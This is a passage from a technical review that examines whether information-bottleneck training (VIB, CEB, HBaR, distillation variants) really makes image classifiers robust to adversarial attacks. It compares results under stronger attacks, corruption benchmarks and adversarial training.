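On ImageNet, CEB networks kept 3% to 21% accuracy under a targeted ten-step L∞ attack, while the plain networks kept less than 1%. An earlier version of Fischer and Alemi's paper used 20 steps of the same size. In that version, the 50-layer CEB network trained without automatically altered images had 0.6% accuracy, compared with 9.0% at ten steps. This network's error on unattacked images is the same in both versions, so the extra steps are the most likely cause of the drop. If so, the ten-step attack had not converged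 on this network. The 152-layer network trained in the same way had about 16% accuracy in both versions, so the extra steps did not strengthen the attack, though restarts or a different loss might.

### Restarts and stronger attacks

Korshunova and colleagues, including Alemi, retested both methods in 2021. For MNIST they copied the original VIB setup and trained ten networks with different random seeds at each β. Under the one-step attack, VIB again looked far more robust than the baseline. But some networks stayed above 10% accuracy even when every pixel could change by 0.5. Since pixels lie between 0 and 1, a change of that size can turn every image into the same grey square, and no classifier can then beat random guessing. The one-step attack, which follows the gradient, had failed to find this simple change.

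They then ran 40-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.2 from different random starting points. The robust accuracy of the VIB networks fell to zero as the number of restarts grew. With a limit of 0.1, enough restarts could make VIB networks less robust than the deterministic baseline. Classifying with the mean code also gave different results from averaging over sampled codes, whereas Alemi and colleagues had seen no noticeable difference.

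For CIFAR-10 they placed the bottleneck on top of an 18-layer ResNet and ran PGD with 20 steps, each more than three times as large as Fischer and Alemi's. With a single start, even some undefended deterministic networks had higher accuracy under attack than the 45.8% reported for an adversarially trained ResNet. A network trained on ordinary images should not be that robust, so this result alone was evidence that the attack was unreliable. Restarts again reduced accuracy substantially.

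Their strongest test combined the two self-adjusting PGD attacks from AutoAttack, each with five restarts, and MultiTargeted, a PGD attack on a margin loss, with ten restarts. The accuracy of every deterministic network fell to zero. The highest-scoring CEB network, with ρ = 2, kept 15.8% accuracy, and results varied widely between networks that differed only in random seed. By comparison, the best CIFAR-10 entry in the RobustBench paper had a robust accuracy of at most 66.56%.

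Korshunova and colleagues also plotted the loss around test images for that best network. The loss was flat over much of the allowed range and then changed abruptly, whereas it sloped smoothly around adversarially trained networks. Where the loss is flat, a gradient attack has no direction to follow, even if misclassified images lie nearby. The bottleneck loss does not penalise errors on perturbed images, so nothing in training keeps the boundary between classes outside the attacker's limit.

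The flatness probably comes from the clustering that CEB encourages. A small change to an image may barely move its activations unless it pushes them into another cluster. Such a network has low superfluous information and small gradients at almost every normal image, but neither quantity measures how far the image is from the nearest error.

They concluded that a bottleneck alone is not a strong defence and that obfuscation had probably inflated the earlier results. They called their experiments "inconclusive" on whether bottleneck networks are more robust than undefended ones at all. Some CEB networks did significantly better than the baseline under the strongest attack. The spread between seeds may partly reflect differences in what the networks learned, and may also reflect an imperfect attack that happened to work better on some networks than on others.

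They did not rule out real robustness to changes much smaller than 8/255, which their loss plots suggested was possible. They also tested only L∞ attacks, so they did not check Fischer and Alemi's 80% under the L2 attack. Fischer and Alemi used a different network, a Wide ResNet without batch normalisation, and retesting that design would address their claim more directly. The ensemble also left out AutoAttack's gradient-free attack, which can succeed where the loss is too flat for gradient-based attacks. Including it could have lowered the 15.8% but not raised it.

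### Later tests

Several later papers still report gains based on weaker evaluations. Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022) cite the obfuscation problem in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* and propose a version of VIB that compares predictions made with and without added noise. They used 20 steps of PGD to attack plain VIB, their own method and adversarially trained networks.

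| Method | MNIST accuracy under PGD | Fashion-MNIST accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| VIB | 41.8% | 4.0% |
| Hua and colleagues' method | 53.7% | 14.1% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 69.8% | 41.9% |

On MNIST, the variational information bottleneck (VIB) appears to give substantial protection, but Korshunova and colleagues had reduced such results to zero by restarting the attacks. On Fashion-MNIST, most of VIB's advantage was gone even without restarts. Adversarial training did better on both datasets.

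*IB-RAR* (Xu, Perin and Picek, 2023) uses a penalty based on HSIC, a kernel measure of dependence also used in HBaR. Without adversarial training, a VGG16 network with the penalty on selected layers kept 35.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, compared with 25.61% when the penalty was applied to every layer. To select the layers, Xu and colleagues trained one network with the penalty on each layer and kept the layers that did clearly better under PGD than ordinary training. This method would select layers where the penalty makes the network more robust, but equally those where it only makes PGD fail, so accuracy under the same attack is likely to overstate robustness.

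In *The Supervised Information Bottleneck*, Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2025) compared VIB, CEB and a new variant on larger tasks. The variant adds a term that rewards less confident predictions. They trained new layers on top of a fixed pretrained encoder and repeated each setting five times. On ImageNet, the bottleneck networks usually had lower ordinary accuracy than the deterministic network but resisted the one-step attack and Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack much better. They left PGD and AutoAttack to future work, so these gains are open to the same doubts as the original VIB results.

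Freezing the encoder makes a large, real gain in robustness less likely. If a tiny change to the pixels can greatly change the encoder's output, the new layers can only discard part of that change. Alemi and colleagues' ImageNet networks had the same limitation.

Their text experiments are less exposed to gradient problems, because one of the two attacks uses only the model's outputs, although randomness in the predictions can mislead attacks of that kind too. They trained on IMDB film reviews and attacked the first 200 test reviews. The output-only attack introduces spelling errors, and the other replaces words. Changing "astounding" to "dumbfounding" made an ordinary BERT classifier label a favourable review as negative. The bottleneck versions resisted both attacks better.

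### Measured information beside robust accuracy

A convincing test of the compression account would report input information and robust accuracy under a converged attack for the same networks, and show that robust accuracy rises as input information falls. Alemi and colleagues came closest with their original experiments. For MNIST, they plotted robust accuracy and an upper bound on input information, each against β. The two curves do not track each other closely. At very small β, the network kept a great deal of information about the input, yet the L2 attack still failed on many images.

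On ImageNet, Alemi and colleagues attacked only the 45-bit network and two deterministic ones. They did not attack the matching network with β = 0, which kept far more information and would have been the natural comparison. The 45-bit network has both a random encoder and the penalty, so the attack results cannot separate the effect of the penalty from that of the noise.

Retesting the MNIST networks would not support the argument that compression makes networks robust. Korshunova and colleagues' attacks reduced VIB's accuracy to zero at β = 0.01, with perturbations limited to 0.2. At that setting, Alemi and colleagues' codes carried only about 10 bits, close to the 3.3 bits needed for ten classes.

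### Images with random corruption

Image corruption is a separate test, in which researchers add noise, blur, fog or compression artefacts to the test images without looking at the network, then measure ordinary accuracy. The test doesn't search for inputs that fool the network, so a misleading gradient cannot make the network look better than it is. Carlini and colleagues point out that a few hundred or a few thousand samples are enough to estimate average performance, but no amount of sampling establishes the worst case. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

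ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark for robustness to image corruption on ImageNet, has 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Its summary score, the mean corruption error, divides a network's error on each kind of corruption by the error of AlexNet, an older network, and averages the 15 ratios. Lower scores are better. If a network misclassifies 40% of foggy images and AlexNet misclassifies 80%, the score for fog is 50%.

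On the CIFAR-10 version, Fischer and Alemi compared a strongly compressed CEB network (ρ = 0), which scored 52.0, with a weakly compressed one (ρ = 5), which scored 61.2 (lower is better). This suggests that stronger compression helped, but they compared only one pair of networks and did not test a plain one. Since none of their 25 smaller networks learned at ρ = 0, the pair probably came from the larger design in Fischer's experiments. The automatic image alterations used in training included changes of brightness and contrast, which are two of the corruptions in the test.

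The table below gives broader evidence from ImageNet. Each cell shows the plain network's error, then the CEB network's. "Altered" means that training included automatically altered images. ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 unmodified photographs that exploit common weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers.

| Network | Ordinary error | Average error on corrupted images | Mean corruption error | ImageNet-A error |
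|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 layers | 24.0% → 22.8% | 60.9% → 56.9% | 77.0 → 72.0 | 96.8% → 94.9% |
| 50 layers, altered | 22.5% → 21.9% | 50.8% → 49.0% | 64.4 → 62.1 | 94.2% → 92.0% |
| 50 layers, altered, twice as wide | 21.8% → 20.2% | 48.9% → 45.5% | 62.0 → 57.8 | 89.8% → 88.1% |
| 152 layers | 22.4% → 21.6% | 56.8% → 51.9% | 71.9 → 65.7 | 93.4% → 91.5% |
| 152 layers, altered | 20.7% → 19.9% | 45.2% → 43.3% | 57.4 → 55.0 | 87.1% → 86.5% |
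| 152 layers, altered, twice as wide | 20.7% → 19.3% | 45.5% → 41.8% | 57.8 → 53.2 | 84.6% → 82.0% |

CEB had the lower error in 89 of the 90 combinations of network and corruption. The exception was contrast in the 152-layer network with altered images, where CEB's error was 0.1 points higher. Choosing ρ by ordinary test accuracy slightly favours CEB here too, but that bias is too small to produce such a consistent result.

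It is less clear how much of this improvement is specific to corrupted images, because CEB also reduced the error on ordinary images by a similar proportion. In the 50-layer network it removed 5% of the errors on ordinary images and 7% of those on corrupted images. The two percentages differ by less than 2 points in five of the six designs. The exception is the 152-layer network trained without altered images, with 4% and 9%. Much of the improvement on corrupted images could therefore come from CEB producing a somewhat better classifier overall. Altering the training images had a larger effect than CEB, lowering the 50-layer network's mean corruption error from 77.0 to 64.4.

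CEB's gains were often largest for noise. In the 50-layer network trained without altered images, it lowered the error under Gaussian noise from 67.3% to 59.6%, but under defocus blur only from 62.7% to 61.5%. CEB trains with Gaussian noise in the last hidden layer, which might contribute to this difference. The networks with ρ = 10 come close to a control for this, because they have the same noise and a penalty weight of only 0.00005. Fischer and Alemi plotted these networks' errors but tabulated only the results for the best ρ for each design.

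CEB networks were also better calibrated on ordinary and corrupted images, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. So that higher accuracy would not explain the result, Fischer and Alemi compared each plain network with the CEB network closest to it in accuracy. The CEB networks were better calibrated at every strength of corruption.

Networks that were more robust to corruption were not always more robust to attacks. Altering the training images made the 50-layer CEB network better on corrupted images but cut its accuracy under the targeted L2 attack from 19.8% to 10.3%. On ImageNet-A, even the best CEB network misclassified more than 80% of the photographs.

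## Bottleneck penalties added to adversarial training

Strong attacks removed most of the robustness that networks trained with VIB or CEB alone had shown, but adversarially trained networks keep much of theirs. Several groups have therefore added a bottleneck penalty to adversarial training. This makes gradient obfuscation less likely, because the loss of an adversarially trained network usually changes smoothly around each image. The penalty's contribution is also easy to isolate by training the same network with and without it.

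### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

minimise E[max loss(h(x+δ), y)],

where h is the network and the maximum runs over every perturbation δ within the size limit. PGD approximates the maximum, typically with ten steps of 2/255 for a limit of 8/255. Each update of the weights then takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

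Unlike mutual information, this objective can tell apart the robust and the fragile 1-bit encoders in the two-feature example.

TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training, trains on the ordinary loss plus a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions on an image and on its attacked version. MART gives more weight to images that the network already misclassifies.

To combine HBaR with adversarial training, Wang and colleagues replace HBaR's ordinary loss with one of these three losses and keep both HSIC terms. One term penalises each layer's dependence on the input, and the other rewards its dependence on the label. They compute both terms on unattacked images only, so the penalty never acts directly on a perturbation.

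### HBaR with three kinds of adversarial training

The table gives accuracies without and with the HBaR penalty, averaged over five runs. The perturbation limit is 0.3 for MNIST, whose pixels run from 0 to 1, and 8/255 for the colour images.

| Data and network | Adversarial training | Ordinary accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Gain under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | PGD | 98.40 → 98.66% | 86.62 → 91.57% | 4.95 |
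| | TRADES | 97.64 → 97.64% | 89.66 → 89.99% | 0.33 |
| | MART | 98.29 → 98.23% | 88.36 → 89.99% | 1.63 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 84.71 → 85.73% | 43.42 → 44.46% | 1.04 |
| | TRADES | 84.07 → 84.10% | 49.38 → 49.43% | 0.05 |
| | MART | 82.15 → 82.44% | 47.97 → 48.21% | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | PGD | 86.63 → 87.91% | 47.25 → 47.60% | 0.35 |
| | TRADES | 85.66 → 85.61% | 52.71 → 53.53% | 0.82 |
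| | MART | 85.94 → 85.52% | 45.48 → 46.99% | 1.51 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | PGD | 59.91 → 63.84% | 20.91 → 21.61% | 0.70 |
| | TRADES | 60.29 → 60.55% | 26.91 → 27.46% | 0.55 |
| | MART | 58.42 → 58.93% | 25.09 → 25.21% | 0.12 |

All twelve gains are positive, and most exceed the spread between runs, so the penalty probably has a real effect. But on the colour images it adds only 0.6 points on average, while switching from PGD training to TRADES adds between 5 and 6. The gain of 1.04 for the smaller CIFAR-10 network may be too high, because a PGD attack with a margin loss found more errors in that network than AutoAttack did, and the gain under the PGD attack is 0.63.

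The penalty also raised accuracy on unperturbed images in most cases, which is unusual for a robustness method. A ResNet-18 trained without adversarial examples reached 95.32% on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training with PGD lowered this by 10.6 points, and adding HBaR recovered one of them.

### Removing each term

Used by itself, the term that penalises dependence on the input helped on MNIST but did great damage on CIFAR-10. If compression made these networks more robust, the term should have helped on both.

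| Terms added | MNIST with PGD training: ordinary / AutoAttack | CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet with TRADES: ordinary / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.40 / 86.62% | 85.66 / 52.71% |
| Input term only | 98.92 / 90.95% | 80.19 / 45.33% |
| Label term only | 98.86 / 88.21% | 84.74 / 51.50% |
| Both | 98.66 / 91.57% | 85.61 / 53.53% |

On CIFAR-10, adding either term alone made the network less robust than plain TRADES, while adding both made it more robust. One explanation is that the input term alone also suppresses information the network needs to recognise the class, which would fit the loss of ordinary accuracy.

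The gain from combining the two terms also depended on their weights. Wang and colleagues list three other settings with both terms on CIFAR-10. One scored 0.69 points above TRADES, and the other two were within 0.1 points of it. The researchers chose the weights by validation performance but used recommended settings for the competing methods, so some of HBaR's advantage may come from tuning.

### HBaR without adversarial training

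Wang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on unattacked CIFAR-10 images and tested it with 20 steps of PGD. With all three parts of the loss, it had 34.85% accuracy under attack, compared with 1.90% without the input term. Without the label term, it never learned to classify. Without the classification loss, its accuracy on unattacked images was 19.30%.

The next table shows what happened as they raised the weight of the input term and held the label term's weight at 0.05.

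| Weight of the input term | HSIC between input and last hidden layer | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No HBaR penalty | 3.45 | 95.32% | 8.57% |
| 0.001 | 43.48 | 95.36% | 2.91% |
| 0.004 | 30.12 | 95.45% | 5.23% |
| 0.005 | 11.56 | 95.44% | 23.73% |
| 0.006 | 6.07 | 95.35% | 34.85% |
| 0.007 | 4.81 | 95.13% | 15.80% |
| 0.008 | 4.44 | 95.13% | 8.43% |
| 0.01 | 4.09 | 92.33% | 2.90% |

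Up to a weight of 0.006, robustness rises as HSIC with the input falls, as the compression account predicts. Beyond that, HSIC with the input keeps falling, but robustness falls too. Wang and colleagues stress that a network must also stay dependent on the label, but a loss of that dependence can't explain the drop in robustness from 34.85% to 15.80%, because HSIC with the label barely moved (from 8.30 to 8.24) and ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. The narrow peak looks more like the result of an attack failing at one setting than a real gain in robustness.

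A later test by Kuang, Liu and colleagues (2023) supports that reading. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Information Bottleneck Distillation*, they report that CEB and HBaR networks trained without adversarial examples have zero accuracy under AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues' own PGD attack had already reduced HBaR's accuracy on MNIST to 8.33%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

The same doubt applies to a conditional bottleneck for spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in discrete pulses. Zha, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck*, report 26.65% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255 without adversarial training. They tested only a one-step attack and two seven-step attacks, with no adaptive attack and no AutoAttack. Spiking neurons also have no true gradient for an attack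 to follow.

### A robust teacher as the reference

VIB uses one reference distribution for all images, and CEB uses one per class. Kuang and colleagues' method, information bottleneck distillation (IBD), uses one per image. A larger network that has already gone through adversarial training, the "teacher", supplies these distributions to train the "student" network.

The student's code is a Gaussian centred on its own features f_s(x), and the reference is a Gaussian centred on the teacher's features f_t(x), both with variance 1. The penalty then simplifies to

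½ ‖f_s(x) − f_t(x)‖²,

so the student pays for differing from the teacher. An attention module, a small set of trained weights, decides which teacher layers to match with which student layers.

IBD also replaces the true labels with the teacher's predicted probabilities. For an image labelled "cat", the teacher might assign 70% to cat and 20% to dog, and the student learns to reproduce those probabilities on both the image and its attacked version. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (2021) introduced this technique before IBD, in a method called RSLAD that trains on a robust teacher's predictions and has no bottleneck term.

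#### What the penalty limits

Kuang and colleagues present IBD as a tighter approximation to the bottleneck objective than VIB. It isn't one, because its penalty does not bound the input information. The teacher's features T are a function of the input, so

I(X;Z) = I(T;Z) + I(X;Z|T),

and the penalty limits only I(X;Z|T), the information that the student has about the input beyond what the teacher's features reveal. In the eight-input example, suppose that the teacher gives every input its own code and the student copies it. The penalty is zero, yet the student holds all 3 bits of input information, 2 of them superfluous. IBD compresses the student only if the teacher is compressed.

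In practice the constraint is even weaker. Before comparing features, Kuang and colleagues average each layer over its channels, the parallel feature maps that a convolutional layer computes. Two channels with values 3 and −1 therefore match a teacher with 1 and 1, because both pairs average to 1.

#### Which part of IBD gives the gain

Kuang and colleagues tested IBD on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 as the student and a Wide ResNet as the teacher. Every row below includes adversarial training.

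| Method | Ordinary accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 82.97% | 47.73% |
| TRADES | 83.74% | 49.58% |
| CEB | 82.87% | 48.87% |
| HBaR | 84.13% | 49.77% |
| Feature matching, true labels | 85.25% | 48.35% |
| Feature matching, predictions of a non-robust teacher | 86.38% | 43.79% |
| Predictions of the robust teacher, no feature matching | 83.37% | 51.48% |
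| Full IBD | 83.17% | 52.11% |

Full IBD is 4.4 points more robust than standard adversarial training, but removing its feature term lowers robustness by only 0.63 points. The teacher's predictions matter far more than the feature term. When feature matching was kept and only the labels changed, robust accuracy ranged from 43.79% to 52.11%. Feature matching with true labels did worse than TRADES, which needs no teacher.

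IBD's gain over RSLAD was larger on other datasets, at 2.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.2 points on ImageNet at 4/255, though on ImageNet IBD lost 1.5 points of ordinary accuracy. Kuang and colleagues tested IBD without feature matching only on CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet figures compare complete methods.

An IBD student trained without adversarial examples reached 25.49% accuracy under AutoAttack, while CEB and HBaR fell to zero. However, its teacher was trained on adversarial examples, so the student's robustness may have come from the teacher.

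#### Late overfitting

Adversarially trained networks often become less robust on new images late in training while still improving on the training images. Kuang and colleagues report each network's results at the end of training and at its best checkpoint, which they chose by accuracy under attack on the test set. Between the best checkpoint and the end of training, accuracy under attack fell from 47.73% to 41.58% for standard adversarial training, from 49.58% to 47.02% for TRADES, from 49.77% to 48.64% for HBaR, and only from 52.11% to 52.05% for IBD.

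Much of a penalty's apparent benefit therefore depends on the checkpoint used for comparison. HBaR leads TRADES by 0.2 points at the best checkpoint and by 1.6 at the end of training. Wang and colleagues report results from the last epoch, so their gains may partly reflect protection against late overfitting, which many regularisers provide. RSLAD, which has no bottleneck term, also hardly declined (51.52% to 51.36%).

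### Two teachers

A student trained to imitate a robust teacher acquires the teacher's weakness on ordinary images as well as its robustness. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* adds a second teacher, trained only on unattacked images. In its double distillation version, this clean teacher supplies the labels for ordinary images, the robust teacher supplies the labels for attacked images, and the student matches only the robust teacher's features. In joint distillation, the student matches both teachers' features.

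| Method | CIFAR-10: ordinary / AutoAttack | CIFAR-100: ordinary / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| RSLAD (robust teacher's predictions only) | 83.40 / 51.49% | 58.05 / 28.39% |
| IBD, one teacher | 83.62 / 51.78% | 58.28 / 29.04% |
| Double distillation | 84.08 / 51.69% | 59.09 / 28.26% |
| Joint distillation | 84.02 / 51.89% | 59.45 / 28.79% |

In Takahashi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, joint distillation beats IBD by 0.4 points of ordinary accuracy and 0.11 points of robust accuracy, or 11 test images. They report no spread between runs, and they did not train the two-teacher versions without the feature term. The nearest method without that term is RSLAD, which is 0.4 points less robust than joint distillation. IBD's lead over RSLAD is also smaller in their experiments than in the original IBD paper, at 0.3 points instead of 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and 0.65 instead of 2.5 on CIFAR-100.

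Takahashi and colleagues score the trade-off by the harmonic mean of ordinary and robust accuracy. Joint distillation gets 64.16 and IBD gets 63.96. Their appendix shows that the gap closes when attacked images count for 85% of the label loss instead of 90%, which raises IBD's score to 64.19.

They also found that the attention module contributes nothing to IBD in one of their two training set-ups. Its weights became equal after about a dozen epochs, and removing it changed robust accuracy from 51.81% to 51.93%. In the original paper, choosing layers by attention instead of by hand accounted for 0.5 of the 0.63 points that the feature term added.

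### More data and larger networks

The highest entry for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 on the RobustBench leaderboard has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, more than 20 points above IBD's ResNet-18. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* with a very large Wide ResNet and 300 million generated images. The leaderboard is not fully up to date. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 adversarially trained models in this category, none published after 2024. The leaderboard does not list the vision transformer from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025), which reached 74.97% under AutoAttack.

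Networks of ResNet-18 size allow a fairer comparison.

| Network | Training data | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with IBD | CIFAR-10 and a robust teacher | 83.17% | 52.11% |
| ResNet-18 with a different image-augmentation scheme | CIFAR-10 | 85.71% | 52.48% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 and 1 million generated images | 83.53% | 56.66% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 and 100 million generated images | 87.35% | 58.50% |
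| Largest Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 and 300 million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-10 and generated images | 95.76% | 74.97% |

A better data augmentation method slightly outperformed IBD on both measures, without a teacher or a bottleneck. Training on a hundred million generated images is associated with a gain of about 6 points, ten times the gain from the feature term. These entries come from different groups with different training recipes, so the differences are not due to the data alone.

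Wu and colleagues' smaller transformer kept 56.85% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack when trained on CIFAR-10 alone, and 73.77% when 90% of its training images were generated. Model size also affects robustness. In Takahashi and colleagues' experiments, going from 11 to 21 million weights raised an IBD student's robust accuracy by 1.7 points, nearly three times the gain from the feature term in Kuang and colleagues' ablation.

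Nobody has shown whether a bottleneck term still helps at this scale. If it mainly reduces overfitting, it should help less with more data. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that current methods would level off near 90% robust accuracy even with unlimited computation, so further gains may eventually require more than scale.

### Information before and after the penalty

None of the three papers on HBaR, IBD and the two-teacher method estimates I(X;Z) in its networks, with or without the penalty. Wang and colleagues track HSIC, but report it only for networks trained without adversarial examples. The papers therefore show that certain extra loss terms are associated with slightly higher robust accuracy, but not that the student or the penalised network holds less information about its input.

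The other explanations have better support. Most of IBD's gain comes from the teacher's predictions. TRADES and HBaR differ mainly in how much they lose late in training, which suggests a regularisation effect. The differences between IBD and its two-teacher successors are about as large as the effect of changing one weight in the loss.

An experiment could separate these by giving the student a robust teacher whose features hold a known amount of input information, or by replacing the feature term with an equally strong regulariser unrelated to information, and measuring the student's information in each case.

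### Adversarial training and the information retained

Adversarial training could also link information to robustness by changing how much information the representation carries about the input. Terzi, Achille and colleagues reported in 2021 that adversarial training lowers the representation's Fisher information about the input, even without a bottleneck term. This is close to what adversarial training optimises directly, since Fisher information and the training objective both concern how strongly the network responds to small changes in the input.

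Pensia and colleagues proved that when a code contains noise, low Fisher information implies low input information. Across networks given different amounts of adversarial training, robust accuracy could therefore rise as measured information falls, even if compression alone does not improve robustness.

A 2019 result seems to contradict this. Engstrom and colleagues adjusted the pixels of an image until its features matched those of an unrelated target image. The adjusted image resembled the target when the network was adversarially trained but not when it was trained normally, which suggests that robust features keep more information about the image.

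The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. Suppose an encoder multiplies its input by 0.01. Anyone with the exact output can recover the input by multiplying by 100. But if the input has variance 1 and the measurement adds noise of variance 1 to the output, the noisy output carries only 0.00007 bits about the input, and its Fisher information is 0.0001. Terzi and colleagues likewise argue that a deterministic network can be invertible and still hold little information in their sense.

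Whether adversarial training "reduces information" thus depends on the measure. For a deterministic network with continuous activations, I(X;Z) is usually infinite before and after training. Adversarial training lowers sensitivity relative to a chosen amount of noise, and low sensitivity to small changes in the input is already close to the definition of robustness.
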